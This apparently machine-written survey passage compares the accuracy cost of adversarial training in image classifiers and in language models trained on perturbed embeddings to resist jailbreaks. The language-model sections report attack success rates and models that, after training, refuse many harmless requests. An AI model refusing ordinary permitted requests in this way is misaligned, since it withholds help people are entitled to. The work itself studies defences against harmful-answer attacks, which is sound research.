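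Bunzel counts two robust models with higher ID accuracy than their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The paper also describes a third, which beats its baseline by 0.17 points. It is the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the Euclidean limit, with 95.51% ID accuracy and 87.28% robust accuracy. Both CIFAR-10 results depend on using a proxy baseline of 95.34%, and against a baseline of 96.0% the two models would fall short by 0.3 and 0.5 points. The ImageNet match is exact, but Bunzel generally used the original training recipes for ImageNet baselines, even where improved ones exist.

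Networks with the same architecture can also differ in their training data. About a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used extra data, and extra images help ordinary networks too, as in the self-training experiment of Raghunathan and colleagues. An ordinary network trained on the same data as the most robust CIFAR-10 model would therefore probably exceed its in-distribution accuracy by more than 1.7 to 2.4 points.

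Two robust networks with the same architecture can also differ a lot in accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. A Swin-B network from 2022 had 75.3% ID and 38.8% robust accuracy, and one from 2024 had 79.1% and 53.1%. The older network was not on the Pareto curve, so part of its lost ID accuracy came from how its developers trained it.

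### Comparing different limits and datasets

Neither uncertainty set contains the other, so the smaller gap under the Euclidean limit does not show that Euclidean robustness sacrifices less accuracy in general. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, well outside a radius of 0.5. But an adversary with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by half the full scale, which the per-pixel limit forbids. Bunzel calls the Euclidean limit the weaker threat, which is reasonable for attacks spread over the whole image.

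ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are also hard to compare. The ImageNet radius is half as large, but ImageNet has bigger images and a hundred times as many classes.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same image size and radius, so the difference between their gaps is more informative. Among exact matches, robust training lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. But the relative increase in error is larger on CIFAR-10, where error roughly triples from about 4% to 12%, than on CIFAR-100, where it rises by nearly two thirds, from about 22% to 36%.

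### Training beyond the test radius

A leaderboard fixes the test radius, but developers can train at a different one. In an early experiment, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255 (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*). Each cell gives ID accuracy, then robust accuracy.

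| Training radius | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.9% / 50.8% | 90.9% / 58.4% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.1% / 51.7% | 90.2% / 58.7% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.6% / 51.8% | 89.4% / 58.8% |

With the extra images, the largest radius lowered ID accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points. That gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs at 8/255 (standard deviation 0.25 points). Without the extra images, robust accuracy rose by 1 point. ID accuracy did not fall steadily, but it also varied more between runs (standard deviation 1.2 points).

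One likely reason for the gain is that networks withstand attacks better on training images than on new ones, so training with a larger radius leaves some margin for new images. TRADES trained at 8/255 reached about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training at 9.6/255. Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES did not benefit from a larger radius in the same way, and they suggest that its stability term already controls the trade-off.

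These networks are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The later ReBAT experiment with a radius of 10/255 had a similar result.

Over a wider range of radii, the loss of ID accuracy is clearer. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained with cheap attacks that take a single step. With the paper's own method, ID accuracy was 89.0% at 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255. Each additional 1/255 therefore cost about 1.5 points, with no sign of the squared growth that theory predicts for the loss near radius zero. (The robust accuracies are not comparable, because the test radius seems to have changed with the training radius.)

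The simplest of the single-step methods had the highest ID accuracy at 8/255, 84.9%, but its robust accuracy was zero. This is a known training failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network keeps its ID accuracy but loses nearly all protection against stronger attacks. A small loss of ID accuracy is therefore a good result only if robust accuracy remains high under a strong attack.

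### Language models trained on perturbed embeddings

Language models can also undergo adversarial training, usually to stop attackers from obtaining harmful answers. Searching for the worst wording of a request is slow because words cannot change gradually. Recent methods instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words inside the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

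$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid e+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid e+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

For a harmful request with embeddings $e$, $y$ is the harmful answer and $\tilde y$ is a refusal. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The second term trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests well, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

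The uncertainty set surrounds only the harmful requests. The quality of answers to ordinary requests is the closest counterpart to ID accuracy, and a low attack success rate corresponds to high robust accuracy.

Fu and Wang trained six models at $\varepsilon=0.05$. They measured utility by how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older reference model, adjusted for answer length. The last column averages the success rates of six kinds of attack.

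| Model | Utility, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% → 36.7% | 60.1% → 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% → 15.8% | 59.8% → 4.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% → 67.5% | 21.2% → 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% → 45.7% | 20.5% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% → 77.1% | 53.8% → 12.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% → 41.8% | 21.7% → 6.1% |

At the same radius, the loss of utility ranges from 14 to 75 points, so the radius alone says little about the cost.

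Fu and Wang propose a penalty that makes the embedding matrix stretch different directions more equally. With it, Vicuna's utility rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while average attack success rose by about 3 points. Llama-2 became more robust at almost the same utility. But Llama-3.1 did worse on both measures, and its utility fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, so some of the improvement in the other models may come from putting less weight on the harmful requests.

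Their theory supports a larger radius, but only for robustness. For a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. In their formula for the trained model, however, a very large $\varepsilon$ with a fixed embedding matrix pushes every prediction towards zero. The bound is then lower than at any smaller radius, even though the model, like a constant classifier, is stable but barely useful.

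### How the measure of utility changes the cost

The loss of accuracy looks much smaller on knowledge tests. *MIXAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations of radius 0.075 with reworded harmful requests. It reports results on a multiple-choice knowledge test, a conversation score, and the share of harmless requests the model answers in a test for excessive refusal. The last column is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

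| Model | Knowledge | Conversation | Harmless requests answered | Any attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2% → 55.8% | 61.4% → 54.3% | 98.8% → 74.0% | 100% → 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.8% → 59.1% | 73.3% → 55.6% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 90% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7% → 75.6% | 85.3% → 62.3% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 100% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% → 80.7% | 85.4% → 70.3% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 100% → 7.5% |

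The models kept nearly all of their knowledge but gave worse answers in conversation and refused many harmless requests. But the refusal rates are unstable. Three training runs of Zephyr-7B that differed only in random seed answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the harmless requests, with the same overall attack success rate.

Developers can avoid part of the loss of utility after training. The method adds small adapter matrices to a model's weights, and developers can multiply these by a constant $\lambda$, much as WiSE-FT mixes two sets of parameters. On Zephyr-7B, values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility. Above 1, the model lost a lot of utility because it refused too often.

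*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines embedding perturbations with a second uncertainty set, a Kullback-Leibler ball within which the method gives more weight to the harmful requests on which the model does worst. Adding this reweighting to one training method lowered average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44% to 21% and left average utility unchanged at about 74%. With the same training method on Zephyr-7B, the reweighting lowered attack success from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

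### What happens at other radii

Few papers on language models vary the embedding radius. *MIXAT* reports results at only one radius. Fu and Wang vary the radius from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they plot the results without listing the values. Zhang and colleagues instead vary the size of the reweighting ball. On Mistral-7B, attack success was lowest at a ball radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger values, while utility stayed fairly stable. They suggest that stronger reweighting concentrates training on too few examples.

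The clearest numbers come from a much smaller model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on ordinary text with perturbed embeddings. One test asked the model to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the other, it had to complete a date range with a later year, and its score was the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. These are the results when the attacked text had half the weight in training:

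| Radius, relative to average embedding length | Names, accuracy | Years, score | Rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.671 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.559 | 0.49 |
| 0.075 | 99.4% | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 99.4% | 0.442 | 0.36 |

Increasing the size of the uncertainty set from 0 to 0.05 lowered the score on years by 0.11 and removed most of the rise in loss under attack. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the score by another 0.12 but reduced the rise in loss by only 0.13. Accuracy on names hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that task would have concluded that robust training did not reduce accuracy.

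These radii are relative to the length of the embeddings, while Fu and Wang's are absolute, so a radius of 0.05 is not the same size in both papers. The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for today's leading models.

### Which of the four views the figures favour

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that most of the ID accuracy lost in robust training is not inherent to the task. At the same radius of 8/255, ID accuracy rose from 84.9% in Gowal and colleagues' 2020 baseline to 93.6% in the most robust model of 2024, and robust accuracy rose by 24 points. Relative to an ordinary accuracy of 96.0%, about four fifths of the earlier loss has disappeared, so that part cannot have been inherent to the task. Some of the remaining loss of about 2 points may be, but the leaderboard results cannot establish this.

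The effect of limited data is harder to separate from the effects of restricted models and poor training methods, because the best networks combine more images with larger architectures and longer training. Experiments by Gowal and colleagues give some support to the limited-data view. Adding 500,000 images without changing the network raised ID accuracy by 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 7.6. Using a network seven times as large, with TRADES and other improvements but no extra images, raised robust accuracy by 6.4 points but ID accuracy by only 0.4. TRADES tends to lower ID accuracy, so this comparison may understate the benefit of size. But ID accuracy stayed near 91% as the number of extra images grew from 200,000 to a million, perhaps because the added images were less relevant to CIFAR-10.

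The fourth view, that the two accuracies rise together, fits the differences between models on RobustBench, where the most robust models also have above-average ID accuracy. But in all 60 exactly matched pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust network had lower ID accuracy than the ordinary one.

Language models' refusals of harmless requests suggest that the uncertainty set was badly chosen. If a ball around the embedding of a harmful request also contains the embedding of a harmless one, training teaches the model to refuse both. Measuring the distances between harmful and harmless requests, as Yang and colleagues did for images of different classes, would help test this explanation.
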